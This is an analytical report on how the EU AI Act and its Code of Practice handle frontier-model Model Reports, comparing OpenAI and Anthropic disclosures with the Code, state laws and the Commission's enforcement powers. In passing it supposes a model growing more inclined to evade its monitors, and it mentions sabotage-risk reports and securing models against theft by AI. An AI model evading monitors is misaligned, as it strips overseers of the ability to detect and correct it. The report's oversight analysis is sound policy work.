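The safety overview contains seven points about the launch, most of them reassuring, but no conditions under which OpenAI would consider its judgement to have failed. OpenAI's Model Report may still include such conditions. A company may leave something out of a public document for many reasons, including that most readers would have no use for it.

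OpenAI also corrected the card on 22 September, revising Astra's scores in a set of health tests because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. A company that finds such an error in a systemic-risk test would have to correct the score and consider whether its case to the AI Office still holds.

### Arguments about risk in Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions). Anthropic states that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

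This resembles the Code's argument for a similarly safe or safer model, except that the Code requires a separate comparison for each systemic risk. If Opus 5 met all the Code's conditions, Anthropic did not have to publish a summary of its Model Report, but it still published a system card. The public therefore loses little from the exemption as long as companies keep publishing system cards for their own reasons.

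One system card can also cover several versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The card links to a redacted Risk Report from August, and a reader needs both documents to get the test results and the broader argument about risk.

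Those documents don't always appear together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 was public by 6 February, when the company first corrected it. Anthropic published its Sabotage Risk Report on the model on 10 February and added links to the card the same day. The public had the test results before it had this part of the risk argument. When a company delivers its Model Report late, the AI Office gets the argument first, in the interim report, and the test results later.

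The public changelog of the Opus 4.6 system card records even small changes of wording. For example, the card had misquoted an earlier Anthropic commitment as covering "all future models" above a certain level of capability. Anthropic corrected this to "all future frontier models", which could be narrower. Only the AI Office can check the changelog of a Model Report for such changes, unless the company publishes it.

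### What OpenAI says about its Model Reports

OpenAI has said more than most companies about how its documents relate to the Code. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026) cites OpenAI's system cards, Model Spec, outside testers and two governance frameworks as support for the Code. It mentions "model reporting" once, in a list of decisions the frameworks help with. It does not say whether OpenAI has submitted a Model Report or where the public could find a summary of one.

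The clearest account of how these documents differ is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May 2026. OpenAI calls it the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. The company writes that it documents its risk assessment results in a Model Report and also publishes details in system cards or other reporting at launch, but it does not call a system card the summary of a Model Report. No other signatory seems to have announced a document called a Model Report summary, though a company could well publish one under a different title.

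A system card could probably serve as the summary, since Measure 10.2 does not prescribe a title or format. But it would have to cover every systemic risk for which publication is necessary, and OpenAI's cards are not organised around the Code. The Astra card, for example, uses the levels of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is older than the Code and separate from it. OpenAI acknowledges that this framework may define catastrophic risks differently.

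OpenAI also writes that Model Reports are "referred to as 'Transparency Reports'" under California's AI law, but it probably doesn't use one document to comply with both laws. California requires publication, while a Model Report contains security details and samples that OpenAI would hardly want to publish. More likely, OpenAI prepares a full version for the AI Office and publishes the less sensitive parts in its system cards.

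The public framework also describes OpenAI's duty to update its Model Reports in weaker terms than the Code:

| The Code | OpenAI's public framework |
|---|---|
| The company supplies an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months | OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report |
| It may skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | OpenAI may skip it if the model's capabilities have not *materially* changed |
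| It may skip it if the model is similarly safe or safer for each systemic risk the company has identified | OpenAI may skip it if the model is similarly safe or safer, with no mention of each risk |
| Serious incidents and near misses can require an update, including those involving a similar model | A serious incident is one of OpenAI's examples |

The second difference could matter most. If further training made a model no more capable but more inclined to evade its monitors, OpenAI's wording would let the company skip the six-monthly update, whereas the Code would not, because the model's propensities had changed. OpenAI may apply the stricter rule in practice, and its unredacted Framework may contain it. Either way, a signatory can't relax its commitments by paraphrasing them, so the Code's wording should prevail.

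Outsiders can question two other passages only because OpenAI published the document. One is about harmful manipulation, a compulsory risk under the Code. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of the other three compulsory risks but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to this one. It thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence operations, which depend heavily on how people use a model. But a Model Report must include an estimate for every systemic risk, so OpenAI should have had one for manipulation by the time it released Astra in September.

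The other passage concerns OpenAI's third and highest cyber tier, which a model reaches if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI describes Astra in almost the same words in its system card. If Astra has reached that tier, the May framework has no higher cyber tier, although the Code requires at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI may have added a higher tier since May or may include one in the version it gives the AI Office, but the public documents don't show whether it has done either.

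### Earlier studies of company disclosure

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared each safety and security measure in the third draft of the Code with companies' public documents. For most of the measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters mostly built on what some developers already did or had promised to do.

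The study can't show how well companies did these things, because a passage in a company's policy is only evidence of a promise, which the company may keep badly. The final Code also differs from the draft that Stelling and colleagues used, so individual matches may no longer apply.

The Future of Life Institute and Reed et al. found further gaps in companies' public accounts of their tests, including untested chemical risks and missing example questions. A Model Report should fill many of these gaps, but the public will benefit only if companies copy some of that material into their system cards.

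### The publication duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on public disclosure. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A company may put all of this in a system card.

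This duty applies whether or not anyone considers publication necessary. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must keep the original for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the kind of information they removed and why. Requiring such descriptions would improve Measure 10.2, because readers of a summary would at least know that something was missing.

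California receives less in private than the AI Office does. The state does not routinely get an unredacted report on each released model, so its officials mostly read what the public reads. The one important exception is that large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The Code sets no comparable schedule for a model that never reaches the market.

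New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to California's law than to the Code. It will require large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Both state laws guarantee the public a minimum amount of information, whereas Commitment 7 of the Code requires developers to give much more detail to the AI Office.

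Companies have a reason to write for several of these laws at once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how this might look. It is based primarily on the Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies, and it includes a section on Model Reports. However, a company that writes a shared document might follow the standard of the less demanding law. California may accept a summary of a risk assessment, but the AI Office is entitled to the full argument.

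### How much should be public

The best reason to publish more is that outsiders can find mistakes and supply evidence that neither the company nor the AI Office has. Comparing OpenAI's top cyber tier with its description of Astra required only two public documents. If companies also published their failure conditions, researchers would know which of their own findings mattered and could tell the company at once.

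Publication would also make companies' choices easier to compare. Martino Lena's proposed taxonomy would help because it would be public. If only officials could see it, customers and researchers would still have to guess why two companies had drawn different conclusions from similar tests.

In February 2026, Christoph imagined a compliance team preparing its company's first Model Report and having to choose between a package for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere could also use. He argues that Europe gains more from the shared package, because companies will adopt Europe's methods worldwide if one package costs less than several. A company could give the same confidential report to several regulators without publishing it in full, provided each could protect it.

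Brundage and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, since information that supports accountability and trust can also help people cause harm. The trade-off is sharpest for details of successful attacks on safeguards and of defences against theft. Almost nobody outside the company and the AI Office needs these details, and an attacker could use them immediately.

Publishing the random samples could also let future models learn the answers from their training data, so their scores would overstate what they can do. Anthropic's test on biological weapons has 33 questions. If a company published five random questions from a test that size with every Model Report and update, about 48% of the test would be public after four reports, or roughly 18 months if updates came every six months. Samwald and colleagues mention keeping test data out of training as one way to make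 results accurate. A company could publish retired questions instead, but those would reveal less about the current test.

Another reason for a private channel is that companies can be more candid. A company that admits a weakness in public may face lawsuits, lost customers and attackers who try to exploit it. Telling the AI Office carries less risk. GovAI finds limited visibility into how companies monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk. A company would probably describe such procedures more frankly to a regulator than on its website, especially if they had recently failed.

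These objections are strong for some parts of a Model Report but do little to justify keeping all of it secret. A company could publish its main argument, its safety margins and most of its failure conditions without revealing how to steal or misuse the model. In the invented case, the sentence "our case fails if anyone gets the model to solve more than 51% of these tasks" would be almost no help to an attacker, but researchers could learn a great deal from it if they could run the test or a similar one.

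Companies have recently promised more openness, but with little detail. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, its signatories agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their frontier models. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. One practical way for those of the ten that also signed the Code to keep the promise would be to publish a summary of each Model Report, whether or not Measure 10.2 makes it necessary.

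## What the AI Office can do with a report

Once the AI Office has a Model Report, it can question the company, demand more information and test the model itself. The Commission can then ask the company to add safeguards or withdraw the model, and can fine the company. Nearly all of this happens after the model has gone on sale.

### No approval before release

Neither the Code nor the AI Act gives the AI Office the power to approve a model. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code (Samwald et al.), the signatory decides whether to proceed, and Measure 7.7 only requires that the AI Office have access to the report by launch day. An official may object to a launch, but the company can go ahead unless the Commission uses one of its formal powers.

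The AI Office has no deadline for answering a report, and its silence has no legal effect. Under EU merger control, by contrast, a merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. With AI models, the Commission can return to a report years later. A company accused of negligence would then have a weak defence if it argued that officials had its report and raised no objection. Signatories accept that even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and officials may not have read the report closely.

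*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models "before release". Article 92 of the Act, which contains the power to evaluate, does not use those words and refers instead to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The claim therefore depends on whether the Act covers unreleased models, which is unsettled. Even if it does, the company would not have to wait for the result of the evaluation before launching.

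The closest thing to a veto is the European Commission's power to order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission may do this before opening proceedings, under the regulation on evaluations and fines that it adopted in July 2026. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects, and the evidence must appear at first sight to show an infringement.

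A Model Report will rarely lead to such an order before launch, because the company can deliver the report on launch day or later. Without a report, the Commission would have to rely on other sources, such as the Framework, an incident report or a whistleblower. After launch, a report that revealed an obvious and dangerous failure could justify an order within days.

A company could challenge the legal basis of an interim ban. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed rules for evaluations and for fining proceedings, and neither provision mentions bans. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. No court appears to have ruled on this.

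### Informal questions and the records behind the report

The simplest step is to ask the company a question. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Act also allows the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures, but does not require one.

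Signatories have to be ready for such questions. Under Measure 10.1, they keep four detailed descriptions up to date and give them to the AI Office on request:

- the model's architecture
- how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the company knows
- the model evaluations, with their results and strategies
- the safety mitigations.

The company must keep these documents for at least ten years after launch. It must also record its processes, measures and key decisions in managing systemic risk, and its reasons for relying on a particular best practice or newer method. It doesn't have to gather this second group of records in one place until the AI Office asks for them.

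In the invented example of the hacking model, an official who wanted to know how the company scored refused tasks could ask for the detailed description of the evaluation, which should already exist. If the official asked why the company allowed ten percentage points for weak elicitation, someone might first have to search minutes and emails for the answer.

The list of detailed descriptions does not include the security mitigations. The gap is small, because the Model Report must describe all these mitigations and the company must also keep track of its measures and decisions on security.

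Measure 10.1 does not set a deadline for replying. A company that stalls breaks a promise it made in the Code, but the Commission must make a formal request before it can fine the company for withholding information.

### The formal steps

The Act attaches a different condition to each formal step:

| Step | Legal condition | How it could arise with the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission wants documents drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or other information it needs to assess compliance | The report gives a score of 41% but does not explain how the company counted refusals |
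| Evaluation by the AI Office (Article 92) | Information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk at EU level | The company can't explain why university researchers got the model to solve 54% of the tasks |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level | The AI Office gets the model to solve 65%, although the dangerous tier starts at 60% |
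| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate | Attackers can easily get past the filters, and the company has no replacement |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company intentionally or negligently broke the Act or failed to comply with one of the steps above | The company knew of the higher scores but kept selling the model without reassessing the risk |

The steps usually follow this order, but the Commission does not always have to complete one before it starts the next.

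### Requests for information

The Commission can request information without suspecting an infringement. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company "shall supply" the information. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for their answers.

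The Commission could use this power to obtain a Model Report that a signatory has failed to file. Article 55 is one of the report's legal bases, so the report probably counts as documentation drawn up under that article. A company that has not signed the Code may have no such document, but the Commission can ask it for the same facts.

A request can also make it riskier for a company to exaggerate. If an official doubts a statement in the report, the Commission can ask the company to confirm it formally and supply the evidence. A false confirmation could lead to a fine.

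The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. The panel must give reasons, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for its work.

### The AI Office's own evaluation

The AI Office can test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which has no veto. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for testing. The first is to check compliance, but the AI Office must first gather information under Article 91 and find it insufficient. A weak Model Report does not meet this condition by itself, because the company filed it under the Code and not in reply to a request. The second is to investigate a systemic risk, in which case the AI Office can read the report and then test the model without first requesting more information. The scientific panel can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert.

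Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, the Commission's 2026 regulation lets officials ask for the model's parameters, its source code, access to the computers it runs on, and ways to inspect and change its internal state while they use it. They can ask for everything the company's own employees can use, and more. They can also set minimum speeds so that a company can't hinder the tests with a slow connection.

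The Commission may require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the company could learn which questions officials ask and train its next model to answer them well.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months, including companies other than the one under evaluation. It only has to take these contracts into account, so it can still appoint a tester with minor ones. Excluding everyone with such a contract would rule out some of the people the AI Office most needs, because many of the most experienced testers work for several developers.

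### Safeguards, restriction and withdrawal

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. Oddly, the provision does not mention Article 55, which sets out the duties on systemic risk. The drafters presumably meant to deal with systemic risk through the separate power to request mitigation measures.

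The Commission can't formally ask a company for better safeguards on the basis of a Model Report alone, even if the report shows that the company's filters fail against a common attack. The AI Office first has to evaluate the model and arrive at a serious and substantiated concern.

Article 93 doesn't expressly require an evaluation before the more drastic requests, which are to restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. These requests only have to be necessary and appropriate. But a withdrawal would be hard to justify as necessary if better filters would solve the problem, so the Commission will probably evaluate the model first unless the danger is obvious.

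The Act calls these "requests", but they work much like orders because a company that ignores one can be fined. During a structured dialogue, a company can avoid a request by offering to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding and close the matter. In the invented example, the company might promise that, until it finishes new tests, it will keep the model from customers who want to run it unattended. This could be faster than a formal request, and the company would keep some control over the remedy.

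### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, although any fine must be proportionate.

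The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four kinds of conduct that can lead to a fine: breaking the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer an Article 91 request properly, ignoring a measure requested under Article 93, and refusing access for an evaluation. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest estimate that later turns out wrong should not lead to a fine, but overlooking an obvious risk could be negligent.

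The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct continued over time, the five years start when it ends. A request for information or access, an invitation to a structured dialogue, or the opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. Court proceedings can extend the ten-year limit.

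Suppose the company launched the invented model on 1 March 2027 without properly assessing its cyber risk and sold it until 1 March 2029. The Commission would have until 1 March 2034 to impose a fine. If it sent a request for information on 1 March 2032, the deadline would move to 1 March 2037, and further steps could extend it to 1 March 2039. But the company would have to keep its detailed descriptions under the Code only until 1 March 2037, ten years after launch, so the Commission would be wise to ask for them early.

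### Whether a misleading report can lead to a fine

It is uncertain whether the Commission can fine a company for a misleading Model Report without first making a formal request. Article 101(1)(b) covers a provider that failed to comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

On a broad reading, the words after "or" stand alone and apply to anything a company tells the Commission. The argument for this reading is that the Act's drafters included a limit in Article 99(5) that they left out of Article 101. Under Article 99(5), the fine for giving false information to national authorities applies only to information supplied "in reply to a request".

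On a narrow reading, the whole provision applies only to Article 91 requests. Article 91 requires each request to warn the company about the fines for misleading information, and this safeguard would achieve little if the Commission could also fine a company that had received no warning. The Commission's summary of Article 101, which isn't legally binding, also refers to "requested information or documents". Courts tend to interpret ambiguous penalty provisions narrowly.

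The narrow reading seems slightly stronger, but a company that relied on it would take a considerable risk. A false report may show that the company did not properly assess or mitigate its model's risks, which would breach Article 55. It may also breach the general duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3). And the Commission can remove the uncertainty by asking the company to confirm the report under Article 91. Officials should probably request this confirmation routinely when they plan to rely on an important statement in a Model Report.

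A report with missing test results would be "incomplete" in the ordinary sense, but the Code allows companies to describe some things at a high level and to deliver most of the report up to 15 business days late. So it would be hard to fine a company for leaving out something nobody had yet required it to provide. A formal request avoids this problem because it specifies what the company has to supply.

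### Whether breaking the Code breaks the Act

Breaking the Code probably does not in itself breach the Act. The Commission can fine a company for infringing "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", and the Code is a separate, voluntary document. If a signatory delivered its Model Report three days after the final deadline but had assessed and mitigated every risk properly, it would have broken the Code without infringing Article 55.

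The consequences are more serious when a company breaks a promise that overlaps with the law. Signatories promise to assess systemic risk before launch, and Article 55 requires providers to assess it. If a Model Report shows that a company never examined the risk of harmful manipulation, the Commission could use the report as evidence to fine the company for breaching Article 55, without having to prove a breach of the Code.

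A signatory that ignores part of the Code also can no longer rely on that part to demonstrate compliance. Like a company that never signed, it would have to show in some other way that it meets its legal duties. This could be difficult if it had told the AI Office it would follow the Code and prepared no other evidence.

The Code also affects the size of a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments made in codes of practice. The article does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the amount. A company that kept its commitments could reasonably ask for a lower fine, but a company that secretly ignored the Code after using it to reassure officials should not expect one.

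Commitments that the Commission has made binding under Article 93 have more force. If a company breaks one, the Commission can reopen proceedings it had closed. A promise in the Code becomes binding this way only if it concerns mitigating a systemic risk, the company offers it again during a structured dialogue, and the Commission adopts a decision.

### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission first used these powers about three weeks after receiving them. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August 2026, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the Commission had already used its powers that week. The later date may come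 from a LinkedIn post she wrote about the requests on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

The safety questions covered much of what a Model Report contains, so a signatory with a good report could have copied much of its answer from it. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure to keep both people and AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators receive, what companies do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. A second group of questions concerned copyright.

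The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models, but said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

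The Commission probably sent its safety questions to far fewer than 30 companies. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies about copyright and about safety and security. Arab48 links this figure to safety and security, but Euractiv and Mondaq link it to copyright. Copyright is more plausible because so few providers have models with systemic risk, and Mätzler writes that those providers received additional questions about Article 55.

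The legal form is also confusing. According to Mätzler, the document was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for certain AI systems, companies have to answer a request only if the Commission makes it by formal decision. They don't have to answer a simple request, but they can be fined if they give an incorrect or misleading answer. Article 91 makes no such distinction for AI models, and a provider must supply the information in either case.

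In practice, the Commission may ask a company twice before fining it. Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request, after which the company risks a fine. This resembles EU competition law, where the Commission often starts with a simple request and follows it with a binding decision. A company would be unwise to count on a second request, since Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

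Each request had to set a deadline, but the Commission does not appear to have published the deadlines. On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies. The content of the replies is not public.

### What followed the requests

The Commission also continued to examine the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 1 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that it was in close contact with both companies and took the matter very seriously, according to Boursorama. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by 24 November the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents.

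An unconfirmed claim, linked to an October Euronews report, is that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The Commission does not appear to have published such a finding. If the claim is true, the finding would have limited legal effect, because Article 92 requires information gathered *under Article 91* to be insufficient before the AI Office evaluates a model for compliance. Voluntary disclosures don't count. The finding would be a good reason to send the two companies a formal request, but an evaluation on this ground could come only after that.

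By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any evaluation, restriction or fine under these rules. This is weak evidence that it is reluctant to act, because three months is a short time for a case of this kind. The Commission has therefore not yet shown publicly how it applies the harder conditions, such as "serious and substantiated concern".

### Staff and expertise

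The AI Office probably has enough people to read the reports. If ten companies each sent it four reports or updates a year, it would receive 40 documents, or about one for each member of its safety unit.

Checking a report takes much longer than reading it. An official who asked for 300 sample records from one evaluation and spent 20 minutes on each would need 100 hours, or about two and a half working weeks, and a report may contain dozens of evaluations. To run its own evaluation, the AI Office would also need test tasks, computing power, secure equipment and specialists in the risk concerned. The unit could probably run a few evaluations at a time, but it could not routinely repeat every company's tests.

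The AI Office can draw on outside experts. *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (The Brussels Times) reports that the Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and Uuk names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Commission can appoint panel members to evaluate a model without an open call, which should save time in an urgent case. But most members presumably have other jobs, so the panel adds less capacity than 60 full-time staff would.

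The Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for companies that build products on other companies' models, so officials can learn of problems from other people. A whistleblower may be the best source on a misleading Model Report, because outsiders can't read it and officials may not know what the company left out. A customer could report that a model behaves very differently from its public description, which would give the AI Office a reason to compare that behaviour with the confidential report.

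*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Before its enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted regulators to focus on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

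Political pressure could also slow enforcement. Soares recalls that when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most companies with the most capable models are American, so the Commission has to expect a similar reaction to a large fine under the AI Act.

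### Access to models

In spring 2026, the Commission struggled to get access to the models it was supposed to supervise. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, Regnier avoided the question. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only public authority that had tested Mythos directly, although the UK is outside the EU and has no comparable law.

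Since August, the Commission has been able to set a deadline for access and fine a company that refuses. This largely solves the legal part of the problem for models on the EU market, but a company that offers a model only to selected partners may still dispute whether it has placed the model on that market.

The AI Office needs a secure place to run tests and people who know how to bring out the model's abilities. If its testers are less skilled than the company's, they may get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the company's report was cautious. A company that cooperates willingly can explain unusual results and help set up the tests. This may be why the Commission begins with dialogue even when it could make a formal demand.

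### The Commission's reply

The Commission says the Act is strong enough. As Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) summarises its position, the law forces companies to assess and reduce risks, and they face very large fines or even bans if they don't. Virkkunen has said the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control. According to Arab48, she pointed to the scientific panel and to the guidance companies receive on how to evaluate their models and how long to allow for it. In her LinkedIn post in August, she wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

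The reply is largely accurate about the Commission's powers. The Commission can demand deeper access than most outside evaluators receive, and a fine of 3% of turnover would matter even to a company with several billion euros in revenue. The reply is less convincing on speed. A company can launch a model on the day it files its report, while officials may need weeks to read the evidence and months to test the model. Customers will be using the model throughout that time unless the Commission finds the danger urgent enough for interim measures.
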